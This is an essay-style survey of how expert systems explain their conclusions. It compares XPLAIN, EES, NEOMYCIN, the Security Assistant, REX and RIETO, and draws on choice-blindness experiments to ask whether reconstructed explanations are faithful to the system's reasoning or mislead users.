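*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more recent objection: sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and introspection is about the process. On this view, a shopper in the stocking experiment could know what it was like to compare the stockings and choose one without knowing that its position had made it more appealing. This may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it is less help to someone relying on an expert's explanation, because "why did you choose that?" is usually a question about causes.

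### Reasons for a choice they did not make

Group averages can show that position affected the shoppers as a whole, but not which shoppers it affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a reason that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then immediately asked why they had chosen it.

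Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches analysed (13 per cent) at the time. Including those they reported in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26 per cent. Making the two faces less alike made no difference. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even when the faces were also dissimilar, people noticed no more than 27 per cent of the switches as they happened.

Some of the reasons participants gave applied only to the face in the photograph they now held. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he picked her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the new photograph, so parts of the real decision sometimes survived. But when independent raters compared the explanations for switched and unswitched photographs, they found no difference in confidence, detail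 or emotion, so listeners would have had little basis for telling which explanations were false.

The participants were largely unaware that this could happen to them. Among those who noticed no switch, 84 per cent said they would have noticed one if somebody had tried it.

The effect found with photographs also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the samples before asking them to try their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

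These experiments avoid one of Ericsson and Simon's complaints, because people were asked for their reasons immediately after choosing. They are open to another, because people could answer from the photograph or the spoonful of jam without searching their memory of the decision. An expert can do the same when explaining a diagnosis with the patient's notes open on the desk. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may invent reasons for their ordinary choices just as freely, since the two kinds of explanation looked so alike. The resemblance doesn't establish this, because a true account can look like a false one. The stakes are also far lower in choosing a face from a photograph than in choosing a drug.

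### Convincing because it is shared

Wick was largely right that human experts reconstruct their reasons. People do fill gaps in their memory with general knowledge, and skilled people have more gaps to fill. Nisbett and Wilson's theory also offers a reason why reconstructed explanations sound so plausible. If the speaker and the listener have the same ideas about what causes what, an explanation built from those ideas will be close to the one the listener would have produced. None of these experiments measured whether reconstructed explanations help listeners understand or decide anything.

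An explanation can be helpful without accurately reporting how the expert reached the answer. The teacher's integration by parts helps the student because it is valid mathematics. But any evidence that experts build their explanations from textbooks weakens the case for treating those explanations as records of how they thought.

At its loosest coupling, REX, like the observers in the job-application study, has the conclusion, a few facts about the case, and a general theory of the field. It will probably describe the expert system's reasoning correctly when the system followed textbook reasoning, and miss anything that a textbook would not suggest, such as a clause that a programmer added to prevent a silly question. The observers could not have done better, and neither could the shoppers, who had no way to go back and watch themselves choosing. An expert system, however, can keep a record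 of every rule it used, so an explainer that reconstructs the system's reasoning is working without a record that it could have had.

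## Can an explanation be readable and still come from the system's own reasoning?

Even from a complete record of MYCIN's inferences, a student couldn't learn why young children can't take tetracycline, because the program never used the reason. Several research groups in the 1980s and 1990s attributed this problem to what was available for the system to record. If its builders supplied the missing reasons, or made the program work in steps that people recognize, a report of what the system did could also be worth reading. The groups disagreed about what to record, who should write it, and whether to capture it during construction or while the system works on a case.

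### XPLAIN and the reasons for a smaller dose

William Swartout began with a program whose explanations were accurate but hard to follow. The Digitalis Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had built at MIT, recommended doses of digitalis, a group of drugs from the foxglove plant that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. The program could translate its code into English. A user who asked how it handled high calcium in the blood was told that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons, a step that was only bookkeeping. A physician might infer from this that the program would lower the dose, but not why.

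In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked why the program was making a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program contained the reduction but not the reason for it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

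A programmer could write the reasons into the program as ready-made text. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, objects that people can change the code without changing the text, which makes the text false. He wanted the reasons to help produce the program, so that the two could not become inconsistent. In his system, XPLAIN, a component called the Writer generates the expert system from medical knowledge and records how it did so.

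People supply this knowledge in two parts. The *domain model* holds facts about causes and effects. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Greater automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also increases automaticity. The *domain principles* are general methods with blanks to fill in. Swartout compares the facts to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, and the principles to what they learn over the next two by watching experienced doctors.

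The principle for anticipating a drug's harmful effects has three parts:

1. **Goal.** Anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
2. **Domain rationale.** Search the domain model for any finding that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug also causes.
3. **Prototype method.** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, keep it the same.

The Writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It selects the principle above, fills in "digitalis" as the drug and searches the model. Low potassium and high calcium both fit the pattern, because each leads through automaticity to fibrillation, just as too much digitalis does. The Writer makes one copy of the method for each finding and attaches both copies beneath the goal in a tree called the *refinement structure*. It keeps breaking goals down until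 it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

The Writer also has to decide what the program should do for a patient with both conditions. The program may reduce the dose twice only if neither finding causes the other and their combined effect is at least as bad as the sum of the two. Otherwise it might cut the dose twice for a single underlying problem. The Writer also requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a fraction, since repeated subtraction could push the dose below zero.

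During a consultation, the finished program prompts for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why?" XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree, looks at the goal above it, and retrieves the match that put the step there. It replies that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and more digitalis both increase automaticity, which may bring on fibrillation, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the physician types "why?" when prompted for calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. In one sample case, the calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

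The program that advises the physician compares a number with a threshold and does a multiplication, without reasoning about automaticity. The Writer used the causal chain earlier, when it added this comparison to the program. XPLAIN's answer is therefore a faithful account of why the step is in the program, based on reasoning that took place once, before there was any patient. If XPLAIN had written the tetracycline rule, its tree would have included the fact that tetracycline damages children's teeth.

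The record has gaps. When the Writer needed numerical weights, XPLAIN asked the developer for them, so it could presumably explain why high calcium lowers the dose but not why by a fifth. It also could not explain the conditions for making two reductions, although Swartout conceded that whether two risks add up is a medical question.

To suit different audiences, XPLAIN lets a developer mark a step in a principle as interesting only to programmers. The explainer then leaves out every step generated from it when answering a physician, though someone maintaining the program can have those steps put back. XPLAIN can also describe the general principle and list the findings it covers, instead of going through a nearly identical rule for each one. Swartout left open how a program should decide which version a particular user needs.

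Generating the program from stated reasons also exposed a medical mistake. The old Advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. While preparing the new knowledge, Swartout's group noticed that myxedema would fail the test for combining reductions. They checked the medical literature again and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. People caught this error because they had to state the justification before the program could be generated. Wick later hoped that an explainer would catch a solver's errors while justifying its answers.

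Swartout had planned to write the record of reasons by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He came to suspect that once a system has enough knowledge to explain a program properly, generating the program takes little extra work. His evidence was one medical program, and XPLAIN had rebuilt major portions of it but not the whole. He also considered analyzing an existing program to recover the principles behind it, but he thought this would need just as much knowledge and might turn up several principles that fit the same code. REX has a similar difficulty when its explainer finds several ways to connect the same cues.

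Swartout thought some explanations need not be strictly true. Teachers tell "white lies", simplified accounts that prepare a student for the correct one. The old Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version used a sliding scale. Swartout suggested keeping the old version so that XPLAIN could explain the simple method first and then how the real one differed. XPLAIN did not yet do this, but the plan included telling the user about the difference. REX does not tell the user when it leaves out the solver's route.

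### Answering the second "why?"

The Explainable Expert Systems (EES) project at the University of Southern California extended this approach. Paris illustrates it in *Explainable Expert Systems* with an adviser that suggests improvements to programs written in Lisp. For a user who wants code that is easier to maintain, the adviser recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both assign values to variables.

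A conventional system could store the recommendation as a rule, but then it couldn't explain the reason for it. In EES, a program writer derives the recommendation. It starts with the goal of applying changes that improve maintainability and finds no plan for doing so, so it restates the goal using definitions from the domain model. It first splits the goal into changes that affect a single expression and changes that require looking in several places. It then replaces "improve maintainability" with its definition, swapping a construct for one with a more general use. SETQ-to-SETF is one such change, and the program writer has a plan for making it. A *design history* records every step, including the restatements.

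Suppose the user asks why the adviser recommends this change. The adviser answers that it is trying to improve maintainability and that this change does so. If the user asks "why?" again, MYCIN's method would move up to the next goal and explain why the system was trying to improve maintainability, even though the user had requested that. EES takes the second question to be about the statement it has just made, as most people would. It uses the definition in the design history to explain that SETF works on a wider class of variables than SETQ.

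EES can interpret the question this way because it also records how it planned its explanation. This record contains the purpose of each sentence, what the system assumed the user already knew, and the other strategies it could have chosen. If the user responds to a definition with "Huh?", EES can try again with examples.

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list nine requirements drawn from the project. They put fidelity first, because users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects what the system knows and how it reasons. Like Swartout, they reject ready-made text, since nobody can ensure that it still describes the program after someone changes the code. They conclude that the explainer must compose its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems.

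Swartout gives another reason why trust should depend on fidelity: expert systems rely on rules of thumb that work in most cases but may fail in unusual ones. A user who doubts the advice needs to see the actual method and the reason for it to judge whether they suit the case. Such an explanation can also reveal that someone is using the program outside its expertise.

The argument works well against ready-made text. It applies less directly to REX, which composes its explanations from a separate body of knowledge, but that knowledge can also fall out of date when somebody changes the solver. Sharing the solver's knowledge does not guarantee fidelity either. RIETO, for example, explains plans from the planner's own knowledge base without consulting a trace. A faithful explainer needs both the system's knowledge and a record of how the system used it.

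Moore and Paris's other requirements mostly concern the listener and the builder:

- The explainer should draw on several kinds of knowledge, including definitions, facts, methods and the history of the case.
- Its text should be coherent and follow the patterns that people use when they explain things.
- It should answer follow-up questions.
- It should have more than one way of answering a question.
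- It should take account of the user's knowledge and goals, and of what it has already told them.
- Developers should be able to add new types of question.
- The explainer should work in different fields.
- It should learn better strategies from experience.

EES met several of these requirements. Developers used it to build systems that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and one that helped physicians prescribe treatment for patients in cardiac intensive care. They reused many of the explanation strategies, though Moore and Paris still expected some fields to need their own.

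### NEOMYCIN and the order of the questions

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls an exchange that changed the direction of his research. GUIDON, the tutoring program built on MYCIN's rules, was discussing a 34-year-old patient with a student. The student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria*, citing the patient's age, and GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for it. MYCIN did have a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. But MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other premises and so had drawn no conclusion, which led GUIDON to treat the student's idea as unfounded.

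GUIDON's reply reflected the state of MYCIN's reasoning but was poor teaching. The student had formed a reasonable hypothesis from partial information, as physicians do, whereas MYCIN did not consider organisms until it had settled the broader diagnosis. Even a clearer report of MYCIN's steps would have described steps that no physician takes.

Clancey sought to make explanations readable by changing the system's reasoning steps. *NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, describes a reorganized and extended version of MYCIN that also serves as a psychological model of diagnosis. The system includes diseases that a physician might confuse with meningitis, and it can group competing hypotheses and focus on one of them. Its designers wrote the diagnostic strategy as metarules, which are rules for choosing what to do next that do not mention particular diseases. NEOMYCIN applies the metarules to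 its medical knowledge during the consultation, so its explainer can describe the general strategy, how it applies to the patient, or both.

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares explanations from MYCIN and NEOMYCIN. MYCIN's WHY command prints a rule but leaves out the plan behind the order of its premises. When NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient named Mary has been in hospital recently, it explains that it is rounding out the diagnosis by looking generally into her medical history, and that it still has general questions to ask. Hasling and colleagues illustrate what they wanted with a simpler case. A program that asks whether a patient is taking any medication could explain that the question is meant to find out about penicillin, but it should add that it asks general questions before specific ones when it can.

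These explanations are faithful because the metarules select the questions, and readable because the designers took the strategy from human diagnosis. The explainer can also describe individual tasks and rules for someone debugging the program. However, this approach requires rebuilding the solver, and it gives knowledge engineers less freedom to use methods that work well but that no person would follow. Wick hoped reconstruction would give them that freedom. Clancey's group reused the diagnostic procedure in HERACLES, a tool for building similar systems in other fields, so some of the rebuilding work was useful beyond the original program.

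The metarules do not supply what Clancey called support. A student could learn from them why the program had asked about steroids when it did, but not why steroids matter.

### Introspecting and concocting

In *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, a report on a four-year project at Ohio State University, Chandrasekaran (1990) distinguishes two ways a system can explain its decisions. It can *introspect*, by examining the record of its problem solving or the knowledge it used, or it can *concoct* a justification that makes the decision plausible without depending on how the system reached it. He cites Wick's work as an approach to concocting justifications, and compares it to a mathematical proof, which can persuade readers without showing how anyone discovered the theorem.

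Chandrasekaran's group, which concentrated on introspection, built expert systems from "generic tasks", types of reasoning such as classification and routine design, each with its own way of organizing knowledge and controlling the search. In an invented medical example, a user asks why the system did not consider portal hypertension, which is high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver. The system answers that it had already ruled out circulatory diseases, that portal hypertension is one of them, and that it does not consider special cases after ruling out the general one. Such an explanation comes from the structure that controlled the search, much as in NEOMYCIN.

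Michael Tanner's part of the project related explanations to the task as a whole. Someone who consults a diagnostic system expects its conclusions to achieve the goals of diagnosis, and may want to know how a particular conclusion does so. An explanation can use the system's own behaviour to show how the conclusion meets those goals.

Anne Keuneke based causal explanations on *functional models*, which describe how the behaviour of a device's parts takes it through a series of states to produce its intended function. An explainer can use such a model to work out how a proposed fault would lead to the observed symptoms. Chandrasekaran says this can justify a diagnosis whether or not the system used causal reasoning to reach it. By his definition, the explanation is concocted if the system reached the diagnosis without the model. Barzilay and colleagues also group this work with REX, because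 the functional model is a separate representation used only for explanation, and the explainer has to derive each explanation specially.

This classification doesn't hold for every use of a functional model. The Ohio State group also built a compiler that generated diagnostic knowledge from functional models. If a system got its knowledge this way, its diagnoses came from the model, and a causal explanation is faithful in the same sense as XPLAIN's. If an expert supplied the diagnostic rules and someone else wrote the model later, the explanation is a reconstruction, even though the user might read the same words.

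Chandrasekaran's economic examples help show why a rule's origin matters. Suppose a system recommends a tax cut to reduce a trade deficit. Its rule might come from a textbook, from a tally in which the deficit shrank after 68 per cent of tax cuts, or from a causal model in which tax cuts encourage saving, investment and production. If the rule came from the tally, the tally is the faithful justification, even though the causal account is the most satisfying to read. A user deciding how far to rely on the advice would then want to know that the deficit did not shrink after 32 per cent of tax cuts.

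Later researchers have also built explanations from models of a system's design. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* describes AskJill, which answers questions about a program that links companies with colleges to retrain workers. AskJill uses a model of the program's tasks, methods and knowledge.

### The Ramstein defence

By 1998, few developers of expert systems wanted to use EES. Barzilay and colleagues thought one reason was that EES requires developers to write abstract knowledge from which it can generate rules, when they could simply write the rules. Developers may find this extra work onerous because it has no obvious benefit for problem solving. They also objected that EES requires one person to be expert both in the field and in communicating it, and that in REX the person responsible for explanations has to reproduce the field's reasoning as well.

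Their alternative divides the work among three people. A knowledge engineer builds the expert system with the help of a domain expert, using any method they like. The domain expert then writes sample explanations. A *communication engineer*, who specializes in presenting information, studies these samples and designs a second representation containing the concepts and relations that people need in an explanation. The knowledge engineer then adds rules that make the expert system fill in this representation while it reasons, and a separate program turns the result into text.

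Barzilay and colleagues used this method in the Security Assistant, which helps software engineers choose defences for a computer system. In their example, the computer system has a site named Ramstein and a data file named "ftdplan", and the danger is that someone will replace the file's contents.

The Security Assistant looks first for a direct defence against each kind of damage. If it finds no complete one, it looks for the attacks that could cause the damage, then the conditions that make those attacks possible, and then defences against those conditions. For example, someone can cause substitution by modifying the file directly. There may be no way to block modification itself, since nobody can disable every editing program. But an intruder must first gain illegal access, possibly through an illegal local login. "Nondiscretionary" security measures, which individual users cannot waive,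 prevent such logins.

While the solver works, it creates entries in the second representation for the defence, the attack, the types of damage, the file and the site. It connects them with simple relations such as *prevents*, *enables* and *causes*. The text program follows these connections in the opposite direction from the search. It begins with the recommendation that Ramstein needs nondiscretionary measures to prevent substitution of the file. It then explains that these measures prevent illegal logins, which may enable illegal access, which may enable modification, which may cause substitution.

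A printed report includes this whole explanation. On screen, the user sees only the recommendation, with links to questions about which damage the measures prevent and which assets they protect. Both versions come from the same representation, and the communication engineer can rank relations by importance to produce longer or shorter texts.

The solver's own version of *prevents* is much less readable. It connects the defence, its location, the damage, the places where the defence prevents that damage, and any other damage that would cancel the defence. The communication version connects only the defence and the damage. This gives a clear sentence, but an engineer does not learn from that relation what could make the defence fail.

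The Security Assistant's explanations are more faithful than REX's because their contents come from the run itself rather than from a separate argument. But the explanations depend on people keeping the two representations consistent. If a knowledge engineer changes a rule in the solver and forgets to change the rule that reports it, the explanation may describe the old behaviour. Moore and Paris found the same weakness in ready-made text.

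Barzilay and colleagues also admit that their design does not easily handle the question "Why are you asking?", because the second representation does not imitate the solver's steps. The design can explain a recommendation once the system has made it. MYCIN's WHY command let the physician get an answer during the consultation, while deciding whether a question deserved a careful reply.

### Comparing the designs

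| Design | What the explanation is faithful to | Extra building work | Fit to the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPLAIN | The reasoning that produced the program | Facts and principles that can generate the program | Leaves out programming details; draws analogies |
| EES | The same | The same, plus strategies for explaining | Answers follow-up questions; tries again after a failure |
| NEOMYCIN | The strategy used on the case | A solver rebuilt around human strategy | General or specific wording |
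| Generic tasks | The strategy and data used on the case | A solver built from standard tasks | Describes steps in terms of the task |
| Functional models | The working of the device, and the diagnosis only if its rules came from the model | A model of the device | Gives a causal account |
| Security Assistant | The parts of the run that its second representation covers | A second representation and rules to fill it in | Longer or shorter texts, on screen or in print |
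| REX | The conclusion and the cues that pass the filter | Separate knowledge of the field and a search | Looser or tighter coupling |

The claims about fit rest mainly on sample output. Swartout asks readers to compare the old Advisor's explanations with XPLAIN's. The difference is obvious, but a better-looking explanation may not lead to a better decision. Barzilay and colleagues report no trial with users.

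The designs differ in how faithfully they would explain the damp wall diagnosis to the householder. The expert system had ruled out a leaking pipe because the householder said the wall had no pipes. A system with an explicit strategy like NEOMYCIN's could explain that it was eliminating possible causes, and that this answer had eliminated one. One built like XPLAIN could add why a pipe would have mattered. A design like the Security Assistant's would mention the pipe only if the communication engineer had provided a way to record causes that the solver rejected. REX would leave the pipe out at the loosest coupling. The first two designs would be the most likely to remind a householder of an old pipe they had forgotten.

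XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN show that an explanation can be readable and still come from the system's own reasoning if the builders design the system around explanation. Redesigning an expert system that already works would take a lot of effort. The Security Assistant's method requires less work, but someone still has to understand the solver well enough to add rules to it. REX leaves the solver unchanged, so it suits a system that is impractical to rebuild, or one whose method would be incomprehensible even if it were recorded perfectly.

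## Does a reconstructed explanation deceive the person who asked for it?

At its loosest coupling, REX's explanation to the householder would include soil and salt but omit that the diagnosis depended on there being no pipe in the wall. Kühn and Birk raised this kind of complaint against their own program, RIETO, in 1993, asking what good a convincing explanation is if nothing guarantees that the solver used the knowledge in it or will use it on similar problems.

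They concluded that the complaint is justified for a system's builders but largely misplaced for its users. RIETO is a good test of that view because it receives only the finished plan, whereas REX receives at least a few cues from the solver.

### No HOW button

RIETO's users ask questions by clicking one of four buttons. "Why?" gives an argument for a value in the plan, such as a cutting speed, and "Why not?" compares it with a value the user prefers. "Source?" gives the book or expert that a rule came from. "Info?" lists every rule that concerns a setting and applies to the job. Kühn and Birk explain in a footnote that there is no "How?" button because RIETO follows a purely reconstructive philosophy.

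RIETO couldn't answer such a question anyway. It works from a plan, the knowledge base and a description of the job. The plan usually comes from the planning program, but an expert or the user could have written it, and RIETO would explain it the same way.

The true answer to "How?" might also be of little use in a workshop. The planner in *Integrated Knowledge Acquisition for Lathe Production Planning* (Kühn, Schmalhofer and Schmidt, 1992) places a new job in a hierarchy of problem classes, takes the outline plan attached to the job's class, and fills it in step by step. To build the hierarchy, the researchers had an expert rate the similarity of pairs of old jobs from 1 to 7, then grouped the jobs statistically. A faithful account of a cutting speed might therefore start with an expert's opinion that two drive shafts were rather alike, which would not help a machine operator who wants to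 know whether the speed will ruin the tool.

### Why not 800?

Kühn and Birk give "why not 800?" as a sample question about cutting speed but do not work out an answer. Suppose a plan calls for a rough cut, which removes a lot of metal quickly, on a cast-iron part. The plan sets the speed at 500 metres per minute and the feed at 0.4 millimetres per turn. The tool has a ceramic tip, the order is urgent, and the casting is slightly off balance. The operator wants to run the lathe at 800 metres per minute.

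The knowledge base contains six rules that might matter. The cast-iron and feed rules are close to examples in Kühn and Birk's report, and the other four are invented.

| Rule | Recommendation | Agrees with 500? | Agrees with 800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron | For a rough cut on cast iron, keep the speed below 800 and the feed below 0.8, or the tool will wear quickly | Yes | No |
| Ceramic | With a ceramic tip, cut at 300 or more | Yes | Yes |
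| Urgent order | If the order is urgent, cut at 700 or more | No | Yes |
| Balance | If the part is off balance, stay below 400 to limit vibration | No | No |
| Steel | On steel, stay below 350 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Feed | For a rough cut, use a feed above 0.3 | Not about speed | Not about speed |

RIETO's pertinence test removes the feed rule, whose conclusion has nothing to do with speed. RIETO also tests whether each rule applies to the job, and removes the steel rule because it cannot prove from the job description that the part is steel. The four remaining rules form the set Q.

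RIETO then runs its consistency test twice, once on the plan as it stands and once with 800 in place of 500. Let S be the rules in Q that agree with the plan, and A the rules that agree with the operator's alternative:

S = {cast iron, ceramic}, A = {ceramic, urgent order}

RIETO shows the operator three groups of rules. The cast-iron rule favours 500 over 800 (S \ A), the urgent-order rule favours 800 over 500 (A \ S), and the ceramic rule is compatible with both (S ∩ A). The operator can then decide whether finishing sooner is worth a worn tool. A trace of only the rules behind 500 could not have provided this useful answer.

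But the balance rule is missing from all three groups. Although it is in Q, it is in neither S nor A because both speeds break it. It is probably the rule the operator most needs to see, because it suggests that 500 and 800 are both too fast. The operator would find it by clicking "Info?", which uses only the tests for pertinence and applicability and so lists all four rules in Q.

The "Why?" button gives even less information. If the operator asks why the speed is 500, the consistency test leaves only the cast-iron and ceramic rules. The specificity test then picks the cast-iron rule, which matches the job more closely and allows a narrower range of speeds. The operator learns that staying below 800 prevents rapid tool wear, but not that two applicable rules oppose the planned speed. RIETO lists opposing rules in reply to "Why?" only when it finds no supporting rule.

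The cast-iron rule would support a speed of 300 or 700 equally well. By the standard that Kühn and Birk borrowed from Hempel, someone should be able to deduce the planned value from the explanation. But the rule sets only an upper limit of 800, and no one can deduce the planned speed of 500 from that.

### The planned, the best-argued and the best solution

Kühn and Birk begin their reply by distinguishing developers from end users. Developers have to check that the planner uses its knowledge correctly, which only a trace can show. End users mainly need an accurate idea of how good the plan is.

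Kühn and Birk then compare three solutions to the same problem:

- **S_O** is the optimal solution, which would work best in practice.
- **S_P** is the solution that the problem solver provides.
- **S_E** is the solution for which the explainer has the most convincing arguments.

Ideally, S_P, S_E and S_O would all be the same. The solver misleads the user if S_P is far from S_O, and the explainer misleads the user if S_E is far from S_O. The distance between S_P and S_E matters less.

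Suppose the best speed for a job is 600, the planner proposes 500, and the explainer finds the most support for 620. The planner is off by 100 and the explainer by 20. The gap of 120 between them doesn't harm the user, and could help by giving them a reason to doubt the plan. An explainer that only replayed the planner's trace would still justify 500.

Kühn and Birk think it reasonable to assume that S_E will usually be better than S_P. A planner has to choose every tool, speed and feed, and it probably has to ignore some relevant knowledge to produce a plan at all. RIETO looks at one setting at a time, so it can consider every rule about that setting.

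This is plausible for a single setting, but the settings on a lathe affect one another. When the operator asks about speed and feed separately, the best arguments might favor a speed of 620 and a feed of 0.7, even though the two together overload the machine. RIETO would detect the conflict only if one of its rules mentioned both settings. The planner at least has to produce a complete combination. Kühn and Birk report no trial comparing RIETO with the planner.

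RIETO also doesn't search for S_E. It starts from the planner's value and considers others when the user proposes one or when it finds no support for the plan. Kühn and Birk criticize trace-based explainers for always favoring S_P, but their own consistency test has a similar bias. An operator who doesn't think to ask about 800 will mostly hear arguments for 500.

Their reply also changes the question slightly. The original complaint was that the explanation gives different *reasons* from the ones the solver used, but the three-solutions argument compares *answers*. In the damp house, the expert system and the explainer both gave the damp-proof course as the cause, so S_P and S_E were identical, yet the householder still didn't learn about the pipe.

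### What is a supporting argument worth?

Users can't measure how far a plan is from S_O, because they don't know what S_O is. They know only whether the explainer has found an argument for the plan. The more often the explainer also finds arguments for bad plans, the less this should reassure them.

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, 800 good and 200 bad. Without any explanation, a user should be 80 per cent confident in a plan. Suppose also that an explainer finds a supporting argument for 95 per cent of the good plans, or 760 of them. The table compares what happens if it also finds one for 80 per cent of the bad plans, or for only 20 per cent.

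| | Finds support for 80% of bad plans | Finds support for 20% of bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans with an argument | 760 | 760 |
| Bad plans with an argument | 160 | 40 |
| Chance that a plan with an argument is good | 760/920, about 83% | 760/800, or 95% |
| Chance that a plan without one is good | 40/80, or 50% | 40/200, or 20% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the ratio of good plans to bad ones:

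odds after the argument = odds before × (share of good plans supported ÷ share of bad plans supported)

The odds that a plan is good start at 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. If an explainer supports 95 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones, its support raises the odds to 4.75 to 1 (4 × 0.95/0.80), a probability of about 83 per cent. If it supports only 20 per cent of bad plans, the odds rise to 19 to 1 (4 × 0.95/0.20), or 95 per cent.

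Even if the lenient explainer's arguments are true, relevant and well written, they should raise a user's confidence by only about three percentage points. Its failure to find any support for a plan is much more informative, and should lower confidence from 80 to 50 per cent. If RIETO is lenient, an operator should pay more attention to a message that it can't justify a value than to most of its justifications.

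A user can't tell from one explanation which sort of explainer wrote it. To find out, someone would have to run the explainer on a set of plans already known to be bad and count how many it supported. Kühn and Birk report no such count, so we don't know where RIETO falls between the two columns.

RIETO might support many bad plans, because some rules are very broad and because it uses the same knowledge base as the planner. The ceramic rule, for example, allows any speed from 300 upwards. Suppose that 120 of the 200 bad plans come from mistaken rules, and the other 80 come from the planner ignoring or misapplying sound ones. A mistaken rule that led to a plan will usually support it as well, so RIETO might find an argument for all 120. If it also finds one for half of the other 80, it supports 160 bad plans, the 80 per cent in the table.

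Kühn and Birk describe RIETO as offering an "independent verification" of the solution. The verification is independent of the planner's procedure but relies on the same facts. Kühn and colleagues explain that an expert collects these facts by marking useful passages in textbooks and company documents and copying them onto electronic cards, which the developers then turn into formal rules step by step. If the expert marks an outdated passage, both the planner and RIETO will rely on it.

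RIETO tests the formal version of a rule but displays the wording on the card, which gives some protection against slips made later in this process. Suppose a card recommends speeds below 300 and a developer enters 800 in the formal rule by mistake. An operator who asks why the speed is 750 would read a recommendation to stay below 300, and would presumably notice the error. But the card can become outdated, as ready-made text can, if a developer later revises the formal rule and forgets to update the card.

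The planner and explainer also draw on partly different sources. The planner's problem classes come from an expert's similarity ratings, while many of the explainer's rules come from textbooks. If the ratings put a job in the wrong class, the textbook rules may well conflict with the plan, and RIETO could detect the error.

### Justifications that look like reasons

The cast-iron rule could reach the operator in either of these forms:

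> The planned speed is 500. This is below the limit of 800 recommended for rough cuts on cast iron.

> The planner chose 500 because speeds for rough cuts on cast iron should be below 800.

The version about the recommended limit is true however the planner reached its answer. The version with "because" makes a claim about the planner that RIETO has no evidence for. If the planner took 500 from an outline plan, that claim is false, even if the rule is sound and the speed is perfect.

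A justification that is clearly labelled as one doesn't deceive anybody about how the system works. RIETO doesn't label its answers this way. It replies to "Why?" by printing the rule, and an operator who has asked why the program's plan contains a certain speed will naturally take the rule to be the program's reason.

Southwick describes research on conversation by Joshi and Webber that suggests a stricter standard than literal truth. In their view, a system must change its answer if it can predict that the answer will mislead the user. RIETO could meet this standard in the lathe example by adding one sentence: "The planner may have chosen this speed for other reasons." Only experiments with users could show whether people would heed this sentence.

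A label is especially important because Kühn and Birk hope that users who can see the system's knowledge will judge its competence realistically. Someone who clicks "Info?" and finds a dozen sensible rules about cutting speed has good evidence about the knowledge base. But the planner may have used only one of them, so the list is a poor reason to trust the planner more.

Southwick is fairly relaxed about truth in explanations. He points out that adults teach children about centrifugal force, the apparent outward pull on anything moving in a circle. It isn't a true force, but it explains what children notice and fits the way they already think, so a physicist needn't correct it. He suggests that expert systems could likewise keep one efficient knowledge base for reasoning and another, built from the user's concepts, for explaining.

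The comparison works for teaching, but much less well for checking an answer. Unlike a child hearing about centrifugal force from a physicist, an operator reading about cast iron may be deciding whether to trust the plan. A convenient fiction about how the plan was produced could hide the fault the operator is looking for. Fidelity was a firm requirement in the design of XPLAIN and EES for much the same reason.

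### Could the user prove the system wrong?

Southwick judges an explanation by whether it enables users to act on a conclusion or refute it, and does not mention the trace. He chose this test because users have to take responsibility for acting on the conclusion. Lacave and Díez similarly say that expert systems need explanations because, without them, users couldn't reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept a right one.

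A faithful trace can fail this test. Suppose the planner's trace has two steps: the job belongs to class 14, and the outline plan for class 14 uses a speed of 500. An operator has no way to dispute that. With RIETO's cast-iron rule, the operator can at least check whether the part is cast iron and whether the cut is rough. An operator with long experience of a new ceramic tip may also know that it survives at 800, and so have good reason to reject the rule.

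Reconstruction fails the test when the explanation leaves out something the answer depended on. Suppose a clerk entered half the lathe's actual power, and the planner chose 500 because of it. A trace would include the power figure, and an operator who knew the machine would spot the mistake. RIETO might instead give the rule about cast iron. The operator could check that rule, find it correct, and accept a needlessly slow plan. "Why not 800?" would be a better question. If the knowledge base has a rule limiting speed on low-powered lathes, RIETO would list it against 800, and the operator might then notice the wrong figure.

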